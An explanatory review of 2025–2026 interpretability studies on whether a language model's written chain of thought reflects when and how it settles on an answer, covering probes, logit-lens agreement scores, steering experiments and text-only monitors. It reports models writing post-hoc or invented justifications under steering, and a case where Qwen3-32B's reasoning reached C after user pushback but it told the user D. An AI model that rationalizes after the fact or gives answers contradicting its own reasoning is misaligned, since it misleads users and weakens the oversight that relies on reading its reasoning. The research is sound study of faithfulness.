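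Individual traces were much less orderly. Bachmann and colleagues sampled 128 continuations per point on problems from AIME 2024 and classed only 15% to 45% of the correct traces, depending on the model, as rising throughout. The rises also came in unexpected places. In one problem about a woman's walking speed, a small Qwen model's chance of success changed little when it set up two equations and solved them for the speed, though a person would probably have expected this to help more than the later steps. The chance rose much more when the model put the speed back into an equation to find the time she spent in a coffee shop.

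### Same ending, same uncertainty, different leading answers

The identity concerns one step at a time. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (September 2026), the paper by Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues that supplied the definition of pₖ, describes whole traces. Its main measures are:

- effective support, the exponential of the entropy, which is roughly the number of answers still in contention
- switches, the number of changes of leading answer, and returns, the number of times an earlier leader comes back
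- path length, the total probability that moves between answers from one reading to the next
- directness, the distance from the first distribution to the last divided by the path length
- commitment time, the point from which one answer stays at or above 80%

Here are three invented traces with two possible answers:

| Trace | Share of A at start, middle, end | Switches | Returns | Path length | Directness |
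|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80%, 80%, 90% | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20%, 80%, 90% | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 80%, 20%, 90% | 2 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.08 |

All three traces end in A and have the same entropy at every point, but A leads throughout the first, takes the lead partway through the second, and loses and then regains it in the third.

To see whether this happens in practice, Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues tested sixteen open-weight models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters on four benchmarks: GSM8K, SVAMP (arithmetic), ARC (science) and the algebra part of MATH. They sorted traces by when the correct answer was in the lead. In a correct trace, that answer could lead throughout, take the lead partway through, or lose the lead and regain it. Models with similar accuracy had quite different proportions of these patterns.

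They also compared traces from different models on the same question. Pairs with similar entropy curves often had different leading answers, and pairs that were both right or both wrong could still follow different patterns. The first finding is less striking than it sounds. If one model is confidently right and another confidently wrong, their entropies match and their leading answers differ, even if neither model changed its answer. The second finding is better evidence because it concerns how the correct answer gained or lost the lead.

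Sampling noise is a bigger problem. The researchers drew only 16 continuations at each checkpoint, and they counted a change from one leader to a tie as a switch. If the true shares stayed fixed at 55% and 45%, two successive readings would still differ in their leader, or in whether there was a tie, about 58% of the time. At 80% and 20%, this falls to about 1.4%. Many of the switches between answers with similar shares may therefore be spurious, and the mixtures of patterns will contain some of the same noise.

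The checkpoints were 16 tokens apart, so they can't show which word caused a change. The limit of 600 tokens per trace is also short for the one reasoning model in the set, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was associated with fewer switches and earlier commitment to an answer. The most accurate combinations of model and task also switched less than average. The combinations with the shortest traces switched more, but their accuracy averaged only 18.6%, so the extra switching may be due more to weak models than to short traces.

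### Do the activations contain the distribution?

All of these results come from counting outputs. The value of pₖ can be 70% for B without any part of the network representing that figure, just as a player's chance of winning a dice game is well defined at every turn even if nothing in the game records it. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that language models may decide what to say as they go, but resampling alone cannot show whether they do.

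Zur and colleagues tested whether Llama's outcome distribution could be predicted from its activations. For ten AQuA questions, they estimated the distribution at each token by resampling, then trained a linear probe to predict it from the activations at that token. For comparison, they trained another probe to make the same prediction from a different model's activations on the same text, using Gemma 2 2B. They scored both by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. The Llama probe scored 0.11 at layer 8 and the Gemma probe 0.19. Always assigning all the probability to the most common answer scored 0.85.

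Zur and colleagues take the gap between the two probes as a sign that Llama's activations may carry information beyond the text. But the text determines the activations, so strictly they can't contain anything more. A better reading is that they hold the relevant information in a form that a linear probe can use more easily. Gemma is also smaller than Llama and may have followed the algebra less well.

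The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers held out some token positions instead of whole questions. Neighboring positions usually have almost the same distribution, so a probe could do well by identifying which part of a familiar trace a position came from. This would help both probes, and it means the 0.11 is weak evidence of how well the Llama probe would work on a new question.

They also tried steering the model. For the book problem, they computed a direction that separated responses ending in "3% profit" from the others, and added it to the activations at different points in the response. This often produced the profit answer when applied before the word "loss" and almost never when applied after it. Across four examples, steering success and the answer's original probability had an average correlation of 0.64 on logarithmic scales. These results are consistent with the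 model's answer being open before the fork and largely fixed after it. But the researchers chose questions on which the model was uncertain, and they sampled only ten steered continuations at each position.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, ran a larger test that held out whole problems. At one uncertain point in each of 500 mathematics traces from Qwen3-1.7B, they took every token with a probability of at least 1% and sampled 128 continuations from each. The rate of correct answers differed by an average of 7.3 points between the best and worst tokens.

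Chance alone could produce that gap. If five tokens all had a true success rate of 50%, the best and worst would still differ by about ten points on average with 128 samples each. At a true rate of 90%, they would differ by about six. The probes provide better evidence. They ranked the tokens of unseen problems better than chance and could outperform rankings based on the model's own next-token probabilities. Using them to choose tokens during generation also raised accuracy. The activations at a word therefore contain some information about how likely the continuation is to succeed before the model has written it, though most word choices probably make little difference.

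## Nine open models compared step by step: five kinds of mismatch

Li and colleagues scored both the latent answer and the text beside it, step by step, in nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the experiments so far measured the latent answer closely but did not score the text. The nine models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 3 27B, three sizes of Qwen2.5, and three "distilled" models, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models on examples prepared with R1. Each model answered 60 to 300 questions from each of seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, logic, planning and tracking swapped objects.

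### Scoring agreement

A rule-based splitter first divides each trace into steps at line breaks, sentence endings and words such as "therefore". For 91% of the 350 traces that people also split by hand, the two step counts differed by at most one. Using the human boundaries changed the agreement score by less than 0.02, so the splitter is probably not a serious source of error.

Every step then gets two yes-or-no labels. The latent label is yes if the correct answer's token is above the study's logit-lens threshold of 0.3. The text label is yes if the correct answer, or a normalized version of it, has appeared anywhere in the trace so far. The agreement score is the share of steps where the two labels match:

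agreement = steps with matching labels / all steps

In this invented trace, a tray holds 6 rows of 4 eggs, 3 eggs break, and the model must work out how many are left. The correct answer is 21.

| Step | Text | Probability of "21" | Latent label | Text label | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tray has 6 rows of 4 eggs. | 0.05 | no | no | yes |
| 2 | That makes 24 eggs. | 0.70 | yes | no | no |
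| 3 | Three of them break. | 0.82 | yes | no | no |
| 4 | So subtract 3 from 24. | 0.83 | yes | no | no |
| 5 | 24 − 3 = 21. | 0.95 | yes | yes | yes |
| 6 | So 21 eggs are left. | 0.97 | yes | yes | yes |

The labels match at three of the six steps, so agreement is 50%, but nothing is wrong with this trace. The answer became predictable at step 2, and the text didn't reach it until step 5.

Across all 63 combinations of model and benchmark, agreement averaged 61.9% and ranged from 4.4% to 91.6%. Averaged over the nine models, agreement was 78% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond but only 27% on ProsQA, a planning benchmark built from made-up category names.

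Other work also suggests that the task matters. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) read the activations of Gemma 3 4B before it had written any reasoning. The correct answer was already the top-ranked word for about 90% of questions that required looking up a fact and 39% to 63% of those that required several steps. In ordering puzzles, the answer became readable only when the model wrote its last reasoning steps.

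The MMLU-Pro scores are odd, however. Four models have about 90% agreement and the other five have 13% to 25%. Qwen2.5 gets 90% at 7B, 19% at 14B and 90% at 32B. This seems more likely to come from how the models format their answers than from how they reason.

Moving the threshold between 0.1 and 0.5 changed mean agreement by less than 0.3 percentage points, presumably because most of the probabilities were close to zero or one. But mean agreement in that test was about 56%, compared with 63% in the main results for the same eight models and seven benchmarks, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

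Li and colleagues also report that written reasoning tends to raise accuracy more where agreement is lower, with a correlation of −0.42 over 35 combinations. The negative correlation depends on ProsQA, where the models got almost nothing right without reasoning and over 94% right with it. When ProsQA is excluded, the correlation is +0.09.

### Both labels follow the correct answer

The score can't detect a move between two wrong answers. If the egg trace had moved from 18 to 27 and never mentioned 21, both labels would be no throughout, and agreement would be 100% despite a latent flip. A trace that is wrong from start to finish can also get a perfect score, which may have raised the scores on hard benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond. This can't fully explain the high scores, because agreement was higher on correctly answered questions in the two models for which the researchers report a comparison.

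Multiple-choice questions cause a different problem. If a trace begins by going through the options, the right one appears in the text immediately, and the paper's timing measure counts this as the answer's arrival even if the model later rejects that option. This probably happened on MMLU-Pro, where the measure shows the answer arriving in the text before it arrives on the lens.

The text label doesn't record doubt either. "Wait, is it really 21?" and "It is 21" both count as arrival. The study therefore measures whether the text has reached the answer, but can't distinguish hesitant reasoning from steady reasoning.

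### The five labels

The researchers sorted the mismatches with five detectors, which fired 168,302 times in total. One step can set off several of them.

| Name in the paper | What sets it off | Share | In the egg trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | A mismatch while the probability changes by less than 0.02 | 58.0% | Step 4 |
| Hidden reasoning | A sharp shift in probability while the text label stays the same | 19.9% | Step 2 |
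| Contradictory state | A mismatch at high confidence | 15.5% | Steps 2 to 4 |
| Silent error correction | A run of mismatches that ends in agreement, with no revision in the text | 5.2% | Steps 2 to 5 |
| Premature convergence | The lens reaches the answer at least two steps before the text | 1.4% | Steps 2 to 5 |

The egg trace fits all five descriptions, although it contains no confabulation, contradiction or error. The names imply much more than the rules require. Li and colleagues acknowledge this for "confabulated", which they use only to describe timing.

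Silent error correction sounds closest to a latent flip that a reader would miss, but its rule also covers cases where the text only catches up with an answer that was already readable. In one of the paper's examples that does fit the description of a latent flip, the lens and the text disagreed for three steps and then agreed again, with no correction in the text.

The labels also overlap. In an audit of 9,613 mismatched steps, 68.4% met the criteria for more than one label, and the most common pair was premature convergence with silent error correction. The researchers had to reconstruct the probabilities from the text because the activations had not been saved, and they say the audit overstates the overlap. In a larger pool of 12,004 traces, 73.1% had only one detector above the cutoff. Even in that pool, premature convergence and silent error correction never occurred alone.

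The main result is the 58.0%, which the paper describes as text written after the answer had stabilized. The rule only requires the probability to be stable, not high, so this text may not be post-commitment. If a trace has listed the correct option and the option's lens probability stays at 0.01, every step counts as confabulated.

The paper's figures suggest that this may have happened often. The detector for premature convergence should fire when the lens reaches the answer two or more steps before the text does. Yet about 85% of confabulated steps, and 99.4% of those on MMLU-Pro, came from traces where it did not fire. In those traces, the lens may have reached the answer only one step before the text, the text may never have stated the answer in a recognizable form, or the text may have reached it first.

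All 5,880 of Gemma 3 27B's mismatches were labeled confabulated, and none of its traces converged prematurely. The researchers attribute this to soft-capping, a technique that limits the size of a model's output scores. They say it compressed the probabilities so much that the other detectors could not fire. But Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Gemma 3 replaced Gemma 2's soft-capping with another method, so the cause is unclear. Leaving this model out lowers the overall share of confabulated mismatches only to 56.5%.

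A closer look at 1,704 confabulated steps better supports the paper's interpretation. The mean probability of the correct answer was 0.85, so most of these steps probably came after the model had committed to an answer. The researchers also stress that the favored answer never changed during these steps, but they had selected steps where the probability barely moved, which nearly guarantees this result. The sample is less than 2% of all confabulated steps.

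Li and colleagues checked the lens against Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into a different prompt and has the model put it into words. The two methods agreed on about three quarters of steps. In nearly all the others, Patchscopes found the answer and the lens did not. Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that the lens is conservative. They also conclude that any mismatch it finds is real, but this doesn't follow, because the lens creates a false mismatch when it misses an answer the text has already stated.

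### Cutting and overwriting the later text

If confabulated steps contribute nothing, removing them from a trace should not change its final answer. The test used traces where only the detector for confabulated steps had fired strongly.

In 2,088 such traces, the researchers cut the text at the confabulated step where the correct answer had its highest probability, then forced an answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than when they cut the same traces at a random step. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some random cuts come before the model has worked anything out, while the researchers chose the other cuts at points where the correct answer looked likely.

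Comparing with a cut one or two steps away is fairer, and it reduces the gain to 2.8 points. The gain was about eight points on logical deduction and object tracking, but zero on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. The researchers suggest that on harder problems the model may still be working out the answer at these steps. They compared cuts only with each other and not with the complete trace, so the test doesn't show how much stopping early would reduce accuracy.

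The second test kept the whole trace but overwrote one confabulated step with text of the same length from another question. Across 1,733 traces, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Overwriting a neighboring or random step lowered accuracy by about two points. The paper concludes that the model ignores the confabulated steps. But a two-point drop is also small, so by this test almost any single step is dispensable.

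One reason may be that the answer is still written elsewhere in the trace. *The Last Word Often Wins* measured this effect in Qwen2.5-3B. Corrupting the last third of a worked solution lowered accuracy by 76 points when the solution ended by stating the answer, but by only 4 points when that statement was removed beforehand. Such tests can therefore show where the answer is written but very little about which steps produced it.

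A more targeted test found large effects from single steps. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, had models follow chains of two to six facts about invented words and write down each intermediate result. They then replaced the activations at one written result with activations from a run where that result was different. In Qwen3-4B, the final answer changed to the one implied by the replacement 77% of the time, compared with 11% when they inserted the activations at a random position. In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it changed this way 55% of the time. Each result in these chains feeds into the next, so later text could still be redundant once an answer has settled, but the findings are evidence against the idea that written steps in general have no effect on the answer.

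Later text can also change an answer the model has already given. When Li and colleagues added "Wait, let me verify each step" after the reasoning and let the model continue, Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy on logical deduction rose from 27.5% to 77.5%, but Llama's accuracy on PrOntoQA, a logic benchmark, fell from 87.5% to 65%. Each figure comes from only 40 questions. Some of the gains may also be due to formatting, since Llama's accuracy on GPQA Diamond started at 0%, far below chance, and rose to 40%.

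### Removing the answer's direction

The researchers also tested whether the signal on the lens affects what the model writes. They took the direction d that the unembedding uses to score the answer's token, and subtracted it from the activations h at the last token:

new h = h − α (h · d) d

Setting α = 1 removes the answer's component. They also tried 3, 5 and 10, and reported the result for whichever strength changed the answer's probability most. At α = 10 the component is reversed and nine times its original size, a much larger change than removal.

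The model's answer switched between right and wrong in up to 38% of cases at 7B. The largest effect was for the distilled 32B model on ProsQA, where the answer switched on 11 of 20 questions (55%). On GPQA Diamond, the rate never exceeded 10%. The paper doesn't compare these results with the effect of a random direction of the same strength. Some of the altered outputs were also broken, repeating one fragment of a word over and over.

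Even a clean effect would be hard to interpret. Zahedi and colleagues added the kind of direction that Li and colleagues removed to the last token in Gemma 3 4B, and could make the model output a chosen word at least 90% of the time, starting from layers 6 to 8. They also tried using it to swap one country for another earlier in the prompt, so that the model would work out a different capital. At one layer, this worked only 2% of the time, while another kind of direction, computed from how changes at that layer usually affect the output, worked 73% of the time. The direction that Li and colleagues removed therefore seems to control mainly which word comes next. Removing it could prevent the model from writing an answer even if the model had not yet settled on that answer, a possibility that Han and colleagues also raise for probes.

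One broken output on ProsQA repeated the fragment "umpus", part of the made-up name that was the correct answer. "Wumpus", another made-up name in the benchmark, contains the same letters. If several candidates share a token, the lens can give it a high probability before the model has selected one. This might partly explain why agreement on ProsQA is so low, and why an answer could look settled at the first step even though the models almost never solved the task without reasoning.

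### Do the internal shifts reveal hidden changes of answer?

Sharp shifts in probability made up a fifth of all detections. Cutting a trace at one of these shifts gave accuracy 4.6 points higher than cutting it one or two steps away. The researchers had expected lower accuracy, because they thought the shifts marked computation missing from the text. In 73 traces where they could cut on either side of the shift, cutting after it gave accuracy 16 points higher than cutting before it, when each was measured relative to nearby cuts. They now interpret many of the shifts as the point where commitment to an answer is complete.

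The shifts are weak evidence of hidden reversals because the lens tracked only the correct answer. A rise from 0.1 to 0.7 could mean that the model had dropped a wrong answer or that it had not favored any answer before.

Sometimes the lens's probability for the answer jumps even though all the reasoning is in the text. In one example, Qwen2.5-14B had to find the minimum of an expression and wrote out an inequality with 16 on one side. The lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00 at that point. At the end of the next step, where the model concluded that the minimum was 16, the probability was 1.00. The researchers concede that for mathematical derivations the lens may measure commitment to an answer's token rather than knowledge of the solution.

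### What the judges were shown

The researchers had three language models label 300 cases to test whether the mismatches can be recognized without access to the activations. Of the models' labels, 82% were premature convergence, and their majority label matched the detector's in only 24% of cases. The paper takes this as evidence that text written after a model commits to an answer looks like normal reasoning.

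However, each judge gave one label to a whole trace, while the detectors label individual steps. If a model commits early and then writes ten more steps, a judge can fairly label the trace "premature convergence" while the detector labels many of its steps "confabulated". The judges also received summary signals from the pipeline, so their labels don't show what a reader could tell from the text alone. A separate check with human annotators has the same limitation, because they saw a summary of the probabilities. The annotators were also all co-authors of the paper.

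### Qwen2.5 and its distilled counterparts

The nine models include three pairs, each made up of a Qwen2.5 model and an R1-distilled model with the same architecture. Distillation was associated with almost no change in agreement at 7B, a rise of 5.6 points at 14B and a fall of 10.6 points at 32B. Without MMLU-Pro, the fall at 32B is 1.2 points.

The mix of labels changed more, especially at 32B:

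| | Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled 32B |
|---|---|---|
| All detections | 17,538 | 25,858 |
| Confabulated steps | 10,096 (57.6%) | 9,674 (37.4%) |
| Contradictory states | 1,246 (7.1%) | 7,480 (28.9%) |

The number of confabulated steps hardly changed, but their share fell because the number of contradictory states grew sixfold. The paper reports this as a fall in confabulated steps and a rise in contradictory states.

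A step can count as a contradictory state if the lens gives the correct answer a high probability before the text has stated it, so the state need not involve two different answers. Across traces, the strength of the contradictory-state signal had a correlation of 0.94 with the strength of the premature-convergence signal. The distilled 32B model converged prematurely in 44% of its traces, more than any other model. The increase therefore probably reflects answers that were readable well before the text stated them, more than text that argued for one answer while the model favored another.

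It is also unclear whether distillation caused the change. *DeepSeek-R1* lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialized in mathematics, as the starting point for the distilled 7B model, and the base versions of Qwen2.5 for the two larger ones. Li and colleagues compared all three with the Instruct versions, which were trained further to follow requests. The models in each pair share an architecture but differ in more than distillation, and the mathematics training or the instruction training could have affected when an answer becomes readable and how soon the model states it.

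## Changing the latent answer by steering and reading what the model then writes

In an unmodified model, anything that changes the latent answer must be in the text, because the text determines the activations. Steering breaks that link by adding a direction to the activations while the model writes. Researchers then check whether the answer changes and what the text looks like when it does. Li and colleagues removed the answer's direction but did not compare the effect with that of a random direction. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made that comparison in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*.

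The experiments tested five instruction-tuned models, two from the Gemma 2 family and three from Qwen2.5, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models had to judge whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima), whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sports was plausible, and whether a statement was consistent with a few facts about the order of some objects. Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

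### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

The probe reads the activations x at that last colon, before the model has written anything. Cox and colleagues let each model answer 500 training questions and sorted them by its final answer. They then computed a direction w:

w = average x when the model went on to answer "yes" − average x when it went on to answer "no"

score for a new question = cosine similarity between its x and w

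A higher score means a "yes" is more likely. "Yes" was randomly assigned to option A or B for each question, so a preference for one letter could not produce good predictions. The table gives the AUROC on 500 new questions. The last row is the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models reasoned instead of answering directly.

| Model | Anachronisms | Social | Sports | Logic |
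|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |
| Gain from reasoning | +1.2 | −0.2 | +9.4 | +9.7 |

The researchers chose each model's best layer using the same 500 questions, so these scores are probably slightly too high. Even so, the probe clearly predicts the model's own answer and not just the correct one. Qwen2.5 1.5B got only 67% of the anachronism questions right after reasoning, so a probe that detected only real anachronisms could not have reached 0.988.

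The probes did much worse on the logic questions. Cox and colleagues suggest that the models work out these answers while they write, and note that the probes did worse on tasks where reasoning helped more. But reasoning helped almost as much on sports, where the average AUROC was 0.91. Within the logic task, the relationship is reversed. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning and had the most predictable answers, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the least predictable. The smaller model was right only 62% of the time, and some of its answers may have been close to guesses, which no probe could predict well.

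The researchers also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis in 50 correct responses for each model and task. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. They take this as direct evidence that the answer exists before the reasoning. The result shows that the models can answer without the reasoning, but a model could work out its answer when the prompt asks for it.

When the researchers instead replaced the reasoning with a version that implied the opposite answer, 52% to 78% of the anachronism answers changed. These answers were among the most predictable in the study, so being predictable did not make them hard to change.

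*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) similarly predicts when a trace will justify a hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Probes applied to the activations before any reasoning detected such cases about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model, did from the whole trace. The study does not establish whether the features the probes rely on influence the reasoning.

### Pushing the answer the other way

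To test for influence, Cox and colleagues added the direction to the activations at every token the model wrote:

new x = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model toward "yes" and a negative α toward "no". The experiment used only questions the model had answered correctly. It pushed the model toward the wrong answer, raising the strength in steps of 2 up to 20. The comparison runs used random vectors perpendicular to w and of the same length.

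The comparison with random directions matters because a strong push in any direction can damage a model's reasoning. A model reduced to guessing would change its answer to a yes-or-no question about half the time, and the rate of changed answers under random directions did level off at around 50%.

The paper plots flip rates as curves without listing the numbers. Pushing along w changed more answers than pushing in a random direction in all 20 combinations of model and task. The difference was largest for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, mainly because random pushes had less effect on these larger models. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, an earlier abstract of the same paper, puts the flip rate at over 50%. The later version says only that steering "often" flips answers, which is a better summary because the results depend so much on the strength of the push. Stronger pushes also produced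 more responses without a readable answer, so most of the curves stop before the maximum strength.

The random directions were tested on slightly different questions, including some that the model had originally got wrong. Its answers to those were probably less stable, which would make the random directions look more effective than they should. The difference in questions is therefore unlikely to explain the advantage of w.

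### Invented premises and conclusions that don't follow

Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge the responses in which steering had produced a wrong answer. It decided whether the reasoning contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed from the premises. In a sample of 200 responses, the results were:

| Premises | Conclusion | Name in the paper | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one false | Follows | Confabulation | 23.5% |
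| All true | Doesn't follow | Non-entailment | 20% |
| At least one false | Doesn't follow | Hallucination | 54% |
| All true | Follows | Sound reasoning | 2.5% |

One model correctly judged a sports sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. When steered toward "yes", it confabulated that Messi was a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In an example of non-entailment, Gemma 2 2B repeated the given fact that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then answered that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

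The paper's abstract mentions only these two patterns, but more than half of the sample had both faults. Some of those responses were incoherent, including one that defended an inappropriate wish with the made-up word "choyevness". The share with both faults rose with steering strength, so the percentages depend on the mix of strengths in the sample. The judge was also somewhat inconsistent, giving 81.5% of the responses the same label when it judged them again.

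A cause that doesn't appear in the text can therefore change the answer while the model still writes fluently, though it doesn't always. Since a valid argument from true premises can't lead to a false conclusion, each response with a wrong answer had to contain a false premise or an invalid step, and a reader who knew who Messi was could have found it. Steering the model from wrong answers to right ones would be a harder test for readers, because the new text could be entirely sound.

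The two patterns suggest that steering can change the answer in different ways. In the lime example, the written reasoning stayed correct, so it can't have caused the wrong answer. In the Messi example, steering may have favored "yes" and led the model to write a premise that fit. Or it may have disrupted what the model recalled about Messi, and the false premise could then have produced the answer. Cox and colleagues argue that false premises that fit the conclusion so well are a sign of intact reasoning, but this doesn't show whether the premise or the answer came first.

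### Steering a reasoning model's decision to use a tool

The same kind of steering works on some models trained to reason at length. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model would call an external tool or reply without one, using two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. A probe predicted the decision before the first word of reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark. Its predictions got worse early in the trace and recovered by the end.

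They computed the direction as the difference between two averages, as Cox and colleagues did, and added it throughout the response. Each cell in the table shows how many decisions out of 100 examples changed at the highest strength.

| Model | Benchmark | From tool to no tool | From no tool to tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
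| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

Steering with a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the decisions, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. Steering changed only 18 to 29% of Qwen3-4B's decisions when its reasoning was turned off. Reasoning made this model easier to steer, perhaps because steering can act on more tokens in a longer response.

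In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the model's only tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it reasoned that the user might want the song and that the available function set the volume, and concluded that it should therefore set the volume to 100.

Two other language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered response with the original and chose one of six labels for the difference. They agreed on the label for 249 of the changed decisions. In 97% of the agreed cases where steering had caused a tool call, the steered model either invented support for the call or noticed an obstacle and dismissed it. This is partly because the model can't make a call without inventing any required information that the user left out.

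When steering had prevented a call, the text more often showed conflict or hesitation. Of 88 such responses, 32 wavered between the two actions and 29 hesitated much more than the original. The judges labeled only 24 of all 249 responses as fluent arguments for the new decision with no visible conflict. Some of the invented justifications may also have read smoothly, since the judges could choose only one label per response, but steering clearly doesn't always produce smooth text.

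Cox and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, hardly responded to w, even on anachronisms, where the probe worked well. They suggest that reasoning models may depend more on what they write. The results for Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B show that this can't be true of all reasoning models and decisions. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS-20B out of their steering tests because it sends each token through only some parts of the network, which they say calls for a different technique. The weak response that Cox and colleagues saw may therefore be due to their method.

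### What a forced change leaves open

The experiments compare a steered response with an unsteered one. They don't show the latent answer changing partway through an unsteered trace, or estimate how often that happens.

An intervention may also make a model behave in ways it otherwise wouldn't. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, changed numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's written additions. When they altered the finished sum just before the model had to copy it, the model copied the altered sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original. They also altered an earlier step, making the change at different layers. The model mostly followed the altered number when the change was in the middle layers, and mostly kept its original result when the change was in earlier or later layers. Kang and colleagues infer that the early layers can detect an error, after which the model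 relies on other information. If so, a model's reaction to a forced change is a poor guide to how it reaches its answer without one.

The meaning of the direction w is also unclear. Adding it could favor one particular answer, or it could make the model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Cox and colleagues applied the logit lens to w and found evidence against a purely general "yes". Words such as "impossible" ranked high at the "yes" end for anachronisms but at the "no" end for sports. This makes sense if w contains the concept that decides each task, since an impossible sentence means "yes, there is an anachronism" in one and "no, it isn't plausible" in the other. But many of the top-ranked words were meaningless fragments. A more direct test would be to add the anachronism direction while the model answers sports questions. The model should call more sentences plausible if the direction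 represents a general "yes", and fewer if it represents "impossible".

The steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge. It could have affected the answer directly, without changing anything the model had settled on before reasoning. Turning the steering off just before the answer would help separate these effects.

### When the reasoning holds and the answer changes

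In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) found a mismatch like the one in the lime example without changing the activations. They asked models a question and then pushed back eight times, with messages such as "Are you sure?" or a suggestion of a wrong answer. In one case, after the first challenge, Qwen3-32B reasoned that the correct option was C but told the user it was D.

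They looked at the first time each initially correct answer turned wrong, and had a language model judge which answer the written reasoning had reached. They call this the "latent" answer, although it comes from the written reasoning. On 700 general-knowledge questions, the reasoning still reached the correct answer in 51% of these first changes when Qwen3-32B used its separate reasoning block, and in 13% when the block was turned off.

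They conclude that reasoning causes the gap. But the percentages exaggerate its effect, because the model changed its answer much less often with reasoning on. The split occurred in about 34 of 67 changes with reasoning and 23 of 179 without. Reasoning made the split somewhat more common, but most of the difference in percentages comes from a sharp fall in cases where the text and the answer both went wrong.

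The researchers also read the model's probabilities just before the answer letter in 80 responses with this split. The correct letter ranked first in 84% of them, and its average probability across all 80 was 0.82. This method is close to forced answering. Measured this way, the latent answer usually still agreed with the trace, and only the answer given to the user was wrong. Li, Krishnan and Padman suspect that the wrong option the user suggested interferes as the model writes its reply. Chance may also play a part if the replies were sampled, because sampling will sometimes pick a wrong letter that has a modest probability, and the researchers selected the cases where the answer was wrong.

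## DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS on easy and hard exam questions

Boppana and colleagues studied when a model settles on an answer in an ordinary reasoning trace, and whether a reader could tell. Steering can force an answer to change, but it doesn't show either of these things. They used unmodified traces from two large reasoning models, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and compared what they could read from the models' activations with what another language model could infer from the text alone.

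The results come from 528 held-out questions in MMLU-Redux and 157 in GPQA Diamond, two benchmarks with four options per question. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, and many of its questions mainly require recalling a fact. GPQA Diamond questions more often require several steps of reasoning.

### Three readings of the same partial trace

The researchers split each trace into steps at its paragraph breaks. From the text up to a given step, they predicted in three ways which letter the model would finally choose:

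- An attention probe made the prediction from the activations.
- Forced answering gave the model's own probabilities for the letters A to D.
- A monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, made the prediction from the question and the partial text.

The monitor was instructed not to solve the question itself, not to treat a review of the options as a preference, and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning. It therefore measures whether the text has shown which way the model is leaning, not everything a reader could work out. A reader who knew the subject could often predict the answer from the question alone.

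Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the probe or the forced answer predicts the final letter before the text reveals it. In a summary on Goodfire's website, they add that the word doesn't imply deception.

### Why the probe had to pool

A linear probe on a single token's activations predicted R1's final answer on MMLU-Redux 31.85% of the time, barely above the chance level of about 28%. The attention probe reached 87.98%, averaged over all positions in the trace.

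An attention probe takes the activations x₁ to xₖ of all the tokens so far, at one layer, and combines them in a weighted average. In its simplest form:

weight of token i = exp(u · xᵢ) / the sum of exp(u · xⱼ) over all tokens j up to k

z = the sum of (weight of token i) × xᵢ over all tokens i up to k

A linear classifier then turns z into a probability for each letter. Training sets both the classifier and the vector u, which determines each token's weight, so the probe can learn to give most of the weight to the few tokens whose activations reveal an answer. The researchers trained it on prefixes of random length so that it would work at any point in a trace.

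A linear probe predicts from the last token, which in free-form reasoning may be a comma or half of a technical term. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't keep a readable copy of its answer at every token. Cox and colleagues could use single tokens because they always read the same one, the colon at the end of the prompt.

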